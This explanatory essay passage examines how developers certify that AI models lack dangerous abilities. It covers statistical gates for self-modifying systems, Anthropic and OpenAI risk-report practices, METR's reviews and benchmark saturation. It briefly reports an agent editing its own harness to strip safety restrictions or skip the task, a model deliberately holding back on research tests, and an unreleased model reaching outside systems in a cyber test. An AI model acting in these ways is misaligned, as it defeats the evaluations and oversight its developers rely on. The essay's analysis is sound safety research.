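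u_n ≤ C · δ_n^β, with β less than 1

where C depends on how much the two groups overlap. Suppose the measurements follow two bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart. One version of the bound is then about 2.7 · δ^(2/3), so making false acceptance 1,000 times rarer lowers the limit on useful acceptance by a factor of 100. If δ_n shrinks like 1/n², the limit on u_n shrinks like 1/n^(4/3), which has a finite sum. The system therefore gets only finitely many improvements. The same happens for any budget that shrinks like 1/n^p with p above 1. A few budgets that shrink more slowly escape this theorem, as Scrivens acknowledges.

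They don't escape a second result, which gives the most that any such gate can achieve in a finite number of steps. For N proposals and a total risk B, the ceiling on the expected number of useful acceptances is

N · Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Δ is the separation, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Scrivens's main example has Δ = 1 and B = 1, so the gate would accept one unsafe change on average if every proposal were unsafe. The alternative is a verifier that never accepts an unsafe change and accepts half of the safe ones. The third column below uses the same formula with a larger separation.

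| Proposals | Ceiling at separation 1 | Ceiling at separation 4 | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 95 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 6,100 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 | 226,000 | 500,000 |

The difference between 87 and 500,000 depends heavily on the separation, which the developer can change. If the measurement is an average over independent trials, its noise shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. Sixteen times as many trials would therefore raise the separation from 1 to 4, if the overlap comes from noise and not from changes that really are close to the line.

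The growing zero-event test works for this reason. Its chance of accepting a harmless change falls only like 1/k^0.2, and these chances sum to infinity, so the test meets both of Scrivens's conditions. In a million harmless proposals it would accept about 56,000, with a total risk of 5 percent. With the same risk and a fixed separation of 1, Scrivens's formula allows about eight. This is consistent with the theorem, because Scrivens assumes that the overlap stays fixed, or at least never shrinks below some level, and a growing test violates that assumption.

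Scrivens's experiments also concern a different kind of gate from a capability test. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) reports trials of 18 gates on a network with 240 parameters that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. None met both conditions. One accepted 37 percent of unsafe changes, while another, retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42. But most of these gates predicted safety from the network's weights without running it. When Scrivens gave three other gates full access to the simulation, two accepted no unsafe changes. A capability test runs the changed system, so the 18 failures are weak evidence against capability tests.

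### Proving that a change is safe

Scrivens's solution is to accept a change only with a proof that it is safe. The proof uses a limit on how much behaviour can change as the weights move. Suppose that moving the weights by a distance d changes the system's behaviour by at most L·d, and that the accepted system is at least a margin m away from anything unsafe. Then every system within m/L of it is safe too, so the gate only has to measure how far the weights have moved.

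For the robot, the margin was 0.326 and L was 44.57, so the gate accepted changes of up to 0.0073. In one run, all 500 changes were this small, so the gate accepted them all, and none was unsafe. Random changes of the size used to test the other gates were 30 times larger, and almost none would have passed. To move beyond the ball, the developer can pick a good system inside it, repeat the full check on that system, and draw a new ball around it. Over ten successive balls, the robot's performance improved by about 10 percent, while its margin shrank from 0.357 to 0.050.

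The proof holds only if the margin m and L are right. Scrivens could calculate L for small networks, but for language models he estimated it from small trial changes and added a safety factor. In a test with a robot arm, one of five runs produced 6 false acceptances in 400 checks, so the margin, L or both must have been wrong. Scrivens also derived a formula for language models. For a network with the dimensions of Qwen-7B, an open model from the 2020s, it gives a ball with room for only about two training steps.

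More importantly, someone has to establish that the system at the centre of the ball is safe, because the ball can extend a test result to nearby models but can't make up for a weak test. In these experiments, a finite test established safety. The robot counted as safe if it avoided the obstacles on 100 fixed routes, and GPT-2 counted as safe if it predicted ordinary text reasonably well. The language model Qwen2.5-7B had to pass 10 adversarial prompts, and it passed all 42 full checks during 200 training steps. When Scrivens used 50 prompts instead, 20 of 49 checks failed and the final model did not count as safe. The ball accepted roughly the same share of steps both times.

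To prove in this way that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a developer would need an exact list of inputs and budgets, a program that decides whether a result is dangerous, and a measure of how far the model is from producing a dangerous result. The list is possible, as the claim about Model M shows. The program is feasible for some hacking tasks but much harder to write for biology. The measure of distance seems hardest, because a language model generates one token after another, and a tiny change in its weights can change an early token and redirect a week of work.

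A ball has the advantage of covering every weight change that stays inside it, including an attacker's, but an attacker has no reason to stay there.

Narrower properties are easier to state and prove. A developer might prove that an update doesn't change the system's network permissions, or that no code in the update can read a certain key. Scrivens notes that his impossibility result may not apply if the developer restricts changes in advance to a kind it has already verified. Formal verification therefore looks more useful for restricting a system's access than for certifying that it lacks a dangerous ability.

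### The Statistical Gödel Machine

A developer can also keep the gate and ask for less than a proof. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, start from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine and replace its proofs with statistical evidence. Each attempt goes like this:

1. The system proposes changes and can try them out on development data.
2. The gate freezes the candidate, the current version, the scoring rule and the rule for stopping.
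3. It sets aside α_k from the error budget before any results come in. That share is gone even if the attempt fails or crashes.
4. Both versions do the same freshly drawn tasks, and the candidate replaces the current version only if the evidence is strong enough.
5. The next proposals start from whichever version won.

One way to measure the evidence is a betting game. The gate starts with a stake of 1 and, on each task, bets a fixed fraction of its current stake that the candidate will do better. If the candidate is no better, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α_k is at most α_k. The gate can therefore check the results after every task and accept the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 1/α_k. If it bets half the stake each time and α_k is 2.5 percent, ten wins in a row are enough.

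Wu and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement stays within the total budget. This holds even if the attempts depend on each other, as long as each test is valid given everything that happened before it. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, prove a similar result for agents that rewrite their prompts and tools. They also find that their gate stops approving changes as the agent nears a perfect score, because the remaining gains are too small to outweigh measurement error and the losses the gate has to allow for on tasks the agent already did well.

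The system must not be able to change the gate. In the Statistical Gödel Machine, the evaluator, the test data and the budget record are in a protected layer, and changing that layer requires a separate argument. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a similar design and warns that an agent that can edit its own harness may remove safety restrictions or get the answers without doing the task.

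There is little evidence that the machine works in practice. In a 2026 revision, Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier and tested two candidates against the existing version, using 25,000 paired comparisons for each. The first candidate was right where the existing version was wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse happened 954 times, so the gate accepted it. The second candidate had looked 0.4 points better in development, but its counts were 401 and 405, so the gate rejected it. The revision also reclassifies an earlier run of 40 proposals as exploratory, because the surviving records don't show that its two accepted changes had passed a valid test.

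In one simulation, accepting every change that looked better in a quick screening led to at least one bad change in 76.5 percent of runs. The full gate accepted no bad changes in 2,000 runs, but needed about nine times as many comparisons. A simple 5 percent test at each step, with no overall budget, also accepted no bad changes and needed slightly fewer comparisons than the full gate. In another simulation, where gains were small, the budget reduced the number of good changes accepted from 1.3 to 0.3 per run.

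These certificates concern improvement on a chosen score, not the absence of a dangerous ability. A change that makes a model a better programmer may well make it a better hacker, and the gate would correctly accept it. To use this method for safety, a developer has to reverse the burden of proof, as the zero-event test does.

### Why the gate eventually stops accepting

Wu and colleagues also prove that a gate of this kind accepts only finitely many changes if the evidence from each attempt is limited, so that no result can be more than a fixed number C times as likely for a good change as for a worthless one. The gate accepts a worthless change with probability at most α_k, so it accepts a good one with probability at most C·α_k. Summed over all steps, the expected number of accepted changes is therefore at most C times the budget.

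With the zero-event test, the ability to certify changes ends abruptly. A developer that can run at most 1,300 trials per change cannot certify any change after step 119, because step 120 needs more than 1,300 clean trials. In the simulations by Wu and colleagues, with at most 512 observations per attempt, the decline is gradual. The gate detected a change with a gain of 0.1 about 24 percent of the time on the first attempt, 5 percent on the tenth and 1 percent on the fortieth. A better test would help, but no test with the same limits could exceed about 15 percent on the tenth attempt.

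The theorem doesn't mean that every safe system must stop improving. For 512 yes-or-no observations, C can be as large as 2^512, so the limit on the number of acceptances can be too large to help predict when they will end. The theorem also no longer applies if the tests keep growing. In practice, the developer has to increase the testing budget as the series grows, accept more risk, or eventually stop making changes.

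### Reusing one test to choose changes

All these calculations assume that each test is new to the system. Suppose a model has a 1 percent success rate at a dangerous task and succeeds on 3 of 299 prompts. The developer trains it to fail on those three and reruns the same 299 prompts. It now fails all of them, but its success rate on other prompts may still be close to 1 percent. The zero-event bound no longer applies, because the developer used the test results to train the model.

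This can happen without anyone tampering with the test. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) let small language models revise their own instructions for school mathematics and keep any revision that scored higher on the same 40 problems. Because a revision could score higher by luck, the models adopted 13 to 21 changes per run even when there was no real improvement to find. Between 72 and 100 percent of these changes failed to help on a fresh set of problems, and the weakest model ended up 4.9 points worse.

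The simplest remedy is new test material for every change. This works, but experts have to write the material, and a fast-changing system uses it up quickly. Wu and colleagues instead draw a new random sample from a large pool after freezing the candidate. The test is valid for the pool even if the sample includes old items. But it doesn't measure how the system would do outside the pool, which matters if thousands of earlier decisions have tuned the system to the pool.

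Old results can also shorten new tests. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier scores to predict how each candidate will do on each task, then runs tasks in random order and measures how far off the predictions are. Bad predictions make the test longer but not less reliable, provided they were fixed before the order was drawn. When a model rewrote its own instructions over six series of rounds, this method needed 19.4 percent of the possible results and made no wrong decisions. Again, the guarantee covers only the tasks on the list.

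Another approach limits how much the system learns about the test. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) helped found the study of what happens when analysts choose each question after seeing earlier answers. Its follow-up, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), describes Thresholdout, a procedure that compares a score on open training data with the score on hidden test data. If the two roughly agree, Thresholdout returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden data. If they don't, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and uses up part of a fixed budget for such answers.

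Thresholdout is better suited to measuring ordinary accuracy than rare dangerous successes. Its privacy bound, a measure of how much the answers can reveal about any one test item, is 2B/(σn), where B is the budget, σ is the size of the noise and n is the number of items. With 1,000 prompts and a budget of ten, keeping the bound at 1 requires noise of 0.02, or two percentage points, which is twice the 1 percent rate the developer wants to rule out. With 100,000 prompts the noise would be small enough, but few dangerous-capability tests are close to that size.

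ZayxShawn's own remedy is a betting test like the one in the Statistical Gödel Machine, with a 5 percent limit on false acceptances for each candidate but no limit for the whole run. A hundred worthless candidates could still produce five false acceptances on average. ZayxShawn argues that an overall correction requires knowing the number of tests in advance and misses real gains. The first objection doesn't apply to a 1/k² budget, but the simulations by Wu and colleagues support the second. When testing for a dangerous ability, missing some gains seems acceptable.

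The problem is worse if the system writes its own tests. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, points out that the classical guarantees assume data and evaluators that don't depend on the learner. When a system produces both, the guarantee may still hold, but nobody has proved it. Sengupta freezes the base model, allows changes only to the parts around it, and logs each decision against a fixed error budget. In the live coding tests, however, Sengupta left out the gate for changes to the harness because it took too long to run.

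### Changes that are safe only separately

Even a gate that makes no mistakes can let danger accumulate if it compares each version only with the one before. Wu and colleagues credit a 2021 study of medical software updates by Feng, Emerson and Simon with describing this as "bio-creep". If each update may be slightly worse than the last, the permitted losses add up. Similarly, if each change to an AI system may raise its success rate on a dangerous task by 0.1 percentage points, ten changes can take that rate from zero to 1 percent. To prevent this, the gate has to compare every version with a fixed limit, as the zero-event gate does.

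Changes that are safe individually can also be unsafe together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose instructions let an authorised group use its stored bank accounts. One update adds Bob to the group and another adds a new account to memory. Either update is safe alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account. In tests on simulated banking tasks, 22 of 157 pairs of individually safe updates were unsafe in combination, compared with 19 of 1,243 on a much broader set of tasks. Another 18 sets of three updates were found to be unsafe together even though every pair within them was safe.

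Checking all the combinations quickly becomes impractical. With ten versions each of an agent's memory, instructions and tools, there are 1,300 combinations that mix at least two of the three, and one more tool adds another 120. A gate that always tests the whole updated system avoids listing the combinations, but it catches a bad interaction only if one of its trials happens to trigger it. Zhang and colleagues instead check combinations just before the agent acts on them. This cut the rate of such failures to 1.27 percent or less. These were failures of behaviour, but new abilities could plausibly arise in the same way, for instance when one update adds a tool and another adds the notes on how to use it.

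A gate also covers only the changes that go through it, and users and thieves can modify a model without asking the developer. When a laboratory uses its models to help design a successor and trains that successor from scratch, there is no small change to certify, so the successor needs the same evidence as the first system in the series.

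## The view that absence is a dated judgment from several kinds of evidence

On the dated-judgment view, the absence of a dangerous ability is a conclusion that particular people reach on a particular date, after weighing test scores against everything else they know about the model. They have to make the judgment again when the model changes, and a developer that trains a new model from scratch has to show again that it lacks the ability. By 2026 the leading developers no longer expected tests alone to settle whether a model lacked a dangerous ability.

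Such a conclusion might read: "As of July 15, our models probably can't double the pace of AI research, and we will look again within six months." It includes no success rate or confidence level. A doctor makes a similar judgment when declaring a patient fit to fly, based on lab results, a medical history and an examination.

### From thresholds to risk reports

The early company policies left less room for judgment. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, defined levels of ability and the precautions each level required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the precautions in place before reaching the next level.

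The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company gave up on having its board approve fixed tests in advance because its best tests changed too often. Instead, it required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also dropped a rule requiring a sixfold safety buffer because nobody could confidently predict how large the buffer had to be. In its public log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its tests up to then had lacked basic elicitation, such as taking the best of several attempts.

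On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote in the same log that ruling out automated AI research was increasingly difficult and that the assessments needed to do so were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which introduced Risk Reports.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, the report must cover evidence about the models' abilities and behavior, the precautions, the remaining risk, and whether Anthropic thinks the threshold has been crossed. If Anthropic determines between reports that a model in internal use poses significantly more risk, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. No particular score is necessary or sufficient for treating an ability as absent, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it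 can't yet specify which evaluations will decide the question.

Safety arguments also rely less than they used to on the absence of dangerous abilities. The argument about misaligned models in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims, and only the first is about missing abilities. It says the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern how likely the models are to have harmful goals and whether the company's precautions would stop them. If the first claim is wrong, the conclusion could still hold, but with less support.

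OpenAI has kept explicit thresholds for longer. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company can't release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" requires safeguards even during development. A group of company leaders makes recommendations, top management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI (2026) still called this framework its foundation in May, when it published a companion document for new legal requirements.

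In August, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a cyber test, OpenAI said its rules were out of date and began rewriting them (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, 2026). By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. A safety case can still include the claim that a model lacks an ability, but the argument reviewers have to accept is that the model is safe enough for its next use.

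### What each kind of evidence adds

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic assessed under version 3.0. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of that part of its system card, shows that Anthropic based its judgment on many kinds of evidence.

Test scores are the most specific kind of evidence and the easiest to repeat. But Mythos Preview beat the best human results on every automated research task, so those scores could no longer rule out a dangerous ability.

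Anthropic therefore also combined many benchmarks into one index and checked whether the index had started to rise faster. The recent slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the analysts placed the bend. A trend can show a change that no single test shows, but it can't identify the cause. Anthropic credited the gains to human research advances, partly because early reports of large gains from AI had not held up when the company investigated them. It also argued that making staff about four times as productive doesn't make progress four times as fast.

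Staff who use a model every day can compare it with the actual job instead of a proxy. Of 18 people surveyed about Mythos Preview, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of being able to after three months of work on its scaffold. The respondents' descriptions of how it fell short of senior colleagues are probably more useful than the count. They said it managed week-long tasks badly, misread the organisation's priorities and didn't check its own work enough.

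An uplift trial measures what people achieve with a model's help. In a trial on writing virology protocols, participants using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. Participants using Opus 4.5, which is older than Opus 4.6, averaged only 5.6 errors. Either the trial was noisy or models don't improve steadily at this task, and in both cases a small difference between two models is hard to interpret.

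Usage data come from real work on a scale no test can match. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases. But a model could write nearly all the code and contribute few of the decisions that determine whether research succeeds, so this figure alone is weak evidence about whether a model can replace researchers.

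Outside testers bring their own tasks and habits. METR and the research group Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its release. On an unpublished machine-learning problem, the model rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers had very little time, so they may have missed abilities that a longer test would have revealed.

### When the evidence agrees for the wrong reason

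Six weak signs of absence can add up to a strong case if they are independent, but they are usually open to some of the same errors. If the company's scaffold is poor, test scores, staff impressions and usage data will all understate what the model could do with a better one. A model that deliberately held back on research would also look weak in all three. And all of this evidence describes what has already happened, so none of it can rule out a sudden jump in ability.

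An invented example gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose each of five kinds of evidence looks reassuring 90 percent of the time when the ability is absent and 30 percent of the time when it is present. If the five are independent, five reassuring results cut the odds that the ability is present by a factor of 3^5, or 243. Now add a 10 percent chance of a shared fault that makes all five look reassuring whatever the truth is. The probability of five reassuring results becomes

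- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9^5 ≈ 0.63 if the ability is absent
- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3^5 ≈ 0.10 if it is present

The odds now fall by a factor of only about six. With ten kinds of evidence instead of five, the factor drops to about four, because ten perfect results suggest that something is wrong with all of them.

A developer whose evidence all shares a fault gains more from one piece of evidence without that fault than from several more with it. This is the main argument for outside review, provided the reviewers bring evidence of their own. A reviewer who only reads the company's report can find errors in its reasoning but can't find out that the model was badly tested. For example, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight.

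### The judgment on automated AI research

Anthropic's claim that its models can't automate AI research has had more public scrutiny of this kind than any other capability claim. When the company cleared Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff members. Its Risk Report that month went further and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research in any field was very low.

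METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines whether the survey could support this, focusing on the answer options. The lowest probability a respondent could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 respondents had thought there was a 40 percent chance that the model would become a replacement for an entry-level researcher, the survey would have recorded no concern.

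The survey's framing leaned the same way. Its title included "ASL 4", the name of the stricter set of precautions, and respondents were told that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The table with the crucial question covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also saw summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations and found no reason to think the company had pressed anyone hard, but thought people might still feel more pressure in a direct exchange than in a survey.

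The published count of zero out of 16 was also wrong. METR (2026) explains in the summary of its original review that one of the five people Anthropic went back to never directly answered the question. The accurate result was 15 people below 50 percent and one missing answer.

METR had two objections that even a perfect survey would not have fixed. The survey question was about replacing a researcher, but AI could speed up progress dramatically without replacing one. If models ran all the experiments, wrote all the code and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress might still become dangerously fast. The report also used AI research as an early proxy for automation in every other field. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it, since a model might become dangerous in some other science first.

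Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original report. It was persuaded by its own measurements of Opus 4.6 and by months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a scientific field. Anthropic had also privately shared further data and examples of the model's mistakes.

This result supports the dated-judgment view, because no threshold test would have counted months of uneventful public use as evidence. But the best evidence arrived after release, too late to help Anthropic decide in February, and evidence of this kind can't help with a model that only the company uses. The finding also covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and by the time METR published it in May, Anthropic had the stronger Mythos Preview.

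The August report covered a more awkward case, an internal "Model 2" that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The threshold had also changed, and the important question was now whether AI had doubled the pace of progress, so that one year brought as much as two would have before. If training had been getting 9 times more effective each year, doubling the pace would make it about 81 times more effective each year (9 × 9).

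In its public report, Anthropic described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

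Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress well enough to tell 1.97 from 2. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.3, which seems optimistic, and were as likely to be too low as too high, there would be a 46 percent chance that the true figure was above 2. Saying that the company is below the threshold is therefore barely more informative than a coin toss, and readers would have learned what they needed to know from a statement that the factor is roughly two.

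In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. She bases this on METR's companion study, which found that progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier. She also reports that Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

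METR's two findings are compatible because the threshold is a safety buffer, designed to be reached before catastrophe becomes likely. Anyone who equated "not yet catastrophic" with "below the threshold" would have missed the warning. METR's review also came out almost four months after the date it covered.

### Objections to relying on judgment

Critics object most often that outsiders can't check the judgment. Cotra (2026) made the general argument in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that talk of auditors verifying companies' safety claims is premature because the claims are too vague to be clearly true or false. She wants outside investigators to produce evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that readers can form their own view without trusting anyone's judgment on hard scientific questions. Publishing it would also help people tell a good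 evaluator from an overly friendly one.

METR's November work fell well short of this, though not by METR's choice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The threshold requires both a doubling of the pace and a plausible link to AI doing the research, and Cotra notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause. Outsiders can therefore examine some of the evidence for the doubling but hardly any of the evidence for its cause.

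Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This argument serves Anthropic's commercial interests, but it has some merit. If the danger is that AI research speeds up too much, publishing how one laboratory did it could make the danger worse. METR was also free to publish its main conclusions and to list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But the argument doesn't justify a summary that sounds more reassuring than the private estimate, since publishing the figure of "roughly two" would have given competitors very little useful information.

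A related worry is that developers judge themselves. Anthropic defines the threshold, picks the evidence and makes the decision. Its policy has some safeguards: at least 200 employees must get the unredacted report, staff can report violations anonymously, and outside reviewers can't have a financial stake in the company. The terms for reviewers have improved too. In the spring, Anthropic could veto the publication of METR's review, although it didn't. For the November assessment, it could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

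But the policy requires a full outside review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic itself has concluded is over the threshold for automated research. A company that wrongly believes its model is below the threshold is therefore not required to get a review, even though that is when it needs one. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board can request a review at any time. METR carried out reviews anyway and caught both the miscounted survey and the close call over the factor of two, so voluntary review has been of some use, but it depends on the company continuing to invite critics.

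The most damaging objection may be that the thresholds move as models approach them. Anthropic's changelog and update log make it possible to follow one of them:

| Date | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Split in two: AI can do all the work of an entry-level researcher, or can dramatically speed up progress |
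| February 2026 | AI packs two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one |
| April 2026 | "Progress" means the abilities of AI systems, not the productivity of researchers |
| July 2026 | Not crossed if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI |

The 2026 changes all loosened the thresholds. Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold in the same month that it found that threshold hard to rule out, and its later clarifications excluded readings under which it would have crossed a threshold sooner. The July version took effect a week before the August report's coverage date. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), says that the February rewrite broke promises people had relied on in making important decisions.

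Anthropic replies that it has always called the policy a living document, that it publishes every change with reasons, and that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July change has a rationale. The threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, one might expect progress to continue at the same pace. But the change also delays the warning. By Cotra's rough estimate, AI has to speed up researchers' own work four to nine times before overall progress doubles, so a company could change drastically while remaining below the threshold.

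Supporters of the new approach can also point to how much the reports disclose. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), writes that he was sceptical of them at first but now thinks he was wrong, because Anthropic revealed a lot of alarming information it could have withheld. For example, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed that its classifiers, the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, had a gap that no one there noticed for eleven months, and it revised its earlier risk rating for that period. A pass-or-fail policy gives a company little reason to reopen a test it has already passed.

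None of these replies gives the judgment an error rate. A developer can use the zero-event bound to work out how often it would wrongly certify a dangerous system, but nobody knows how often a panel of executives reading a 186-page report would do so. METR's advice would make it possible to start finding out. It asked Anthropic to survey more people with neutrally worded questions and to let them give any percentage, or at least to offer an option such as "<1% chance". Such estimates can turn out to be wrong, so after a few years people could see whose judgment deserves trust.

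## Whether the tests are still hard enough to show a limit

Developers began relying on judgment largely because their models had started passing the tests. A test is saturated when systems score so high on it that it no longer shows the limits of their ability. The zero-event bound, the rule-out, and the gate that holds every version to a fixed limit all depend on systems failing the test, so a saturated test can't support any of them.

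### Why easy tasks carry little information

In the Rasch model, a standard model of test results, the probability P that a system completes a task depends only on the system's ability minus the task's difficulty:

P = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A system has an even chance of completing a task whose difficulty matches its ability, and each further point of ability multiplies its odds of success by about 2.7. If P is the probability of success, the information one attempt gives about the system's ability is proportional to P(1 − P). This is 0.25 for a task the system completes half the time, but only 0.0196, about a thirteenth as much, for a task it completes 98 percent of the time. The standard error of the ability estimate is therefore about 0.3 points with 50 of the harder tasks and about 1 point with 50 of the easier ones.

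A perfect score sets no upper limit on a system's ability. The more able a system is, the more likely it is to get everything right, so the ability that best fits a perfect score is infinite. Applying the zero-event bound to failures does give a lower limit. If a system completes 20 out of 20 equally hard tasks, its success rate on such tasks is at least 86 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

Suppose a model's odds of success halve each time a task takes people twice as long. A model that completes half of all 50-hour tasks would complete 98 percent of one-hour tasks, and a model that completes half of all 100-hour tasks would complete 99 percent. Telling the two apart takes roughly 1,000 one-hour tasks or 54 fifty-hour tasks, if testers accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of noticing the difference. The short tasks require less human work in total, 1,000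 hours against 2,700. But the models' scores on them differ by only one percentage point, so one broken task in every hundred would lower the better model's score to about what the weaker model would get on a test with no faults. Anthropic found grading failures and other faults in its own research tests while evaluating Opus 4.6.

### The tests that Opus 4.6 outgrew

In early 2025, companies could still point to low scores as a reason to release a model. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, the researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". For automated AI research he was about right. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 reached most of the marks in Anthropic's first research suite:

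| Task | Mark | Best result | Human work at the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code | 100-fold | 190-fold (427-fold with an experimental scaffold) | 1–8 hours |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4-fold | 34-fold | 4–8 hours |
| Build a scaffold for a weaker model | 0.9 | 0.975 | 8 hours |
| Train a four-legged robot | 12 | 22 | 4 hours |
| Forecast a time series, medium version | error of 5.8 | 5.76 | 8 hours |
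| Forecast a time series, hard version | error of 5.3 | 5.86 (missed) | not stated |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 90% of complex tests | 66% (missed) | 40 hours |

Only the hard forecasting task and the compiler still showed a limit, and Anthropic said it would stop using the suite. The second suite had stopped ruling anything out one model earlier, when Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, above the 0.6 threshold.

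The 427-fold speedup was more than four times the threshold, and the model's average result was also above 100-fold. Speedups have no maximum, so this task can still rank models. But Anthropic's conversion of speedups into human time stops at 40 hours, so the result shows only that the model did more than 40 hours of expert work. Once models pass the threshold, higher scores don't help rule out a dangerous ability.

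Only some of the biology tests were still hard enough to show a limit. Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to pass the rule-out thresholds on all six short tasks in computational biology, and it scored 0.483 on a set of virology questions where experts average 0.221. But no model could design DNA fragments that both assembled reliably and got past DNA suppliers' screening.

### When the hardest available tasks are too easy

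In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. METR could not set an upper bound, and said that doing so through testing alone would require more hard tasks that were ready to use.

METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model had occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it had focused on the wrong measures of success. The results also looked roughly in line with the existing trend, and Anthropic had shared a little evidence supporting this.

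In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied more on trends. It tried to put an upper limit on the risk from the next six months of development by extrapolating from past progress, assuming no break in the trend. That assumption is weakest for a system that speeds up its own development. A result that fits the trend is also reassuring only while the trend stays well below the dangerous level.

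Public cybersecurity tests have also become too easy to show a limit. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that its agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 his team considered the benchmarks "totally saturated" (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). Slater's company builds such agents, so he stands to benefit from this claim. Private tests have stayed hard for longer, and Opus 4.6 still failed many of Anthropic's hardest cyber tasks.

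Even tests that experts designed to stay hard for years have become too easy sooner than that. When FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. By September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

A partly saturated set of benchmarks can still give an estimate, but an imprecise one. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how hard a task the model can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so the usual curve no longer fitted well. The estimate was between 8 minutes and an hour of human work.

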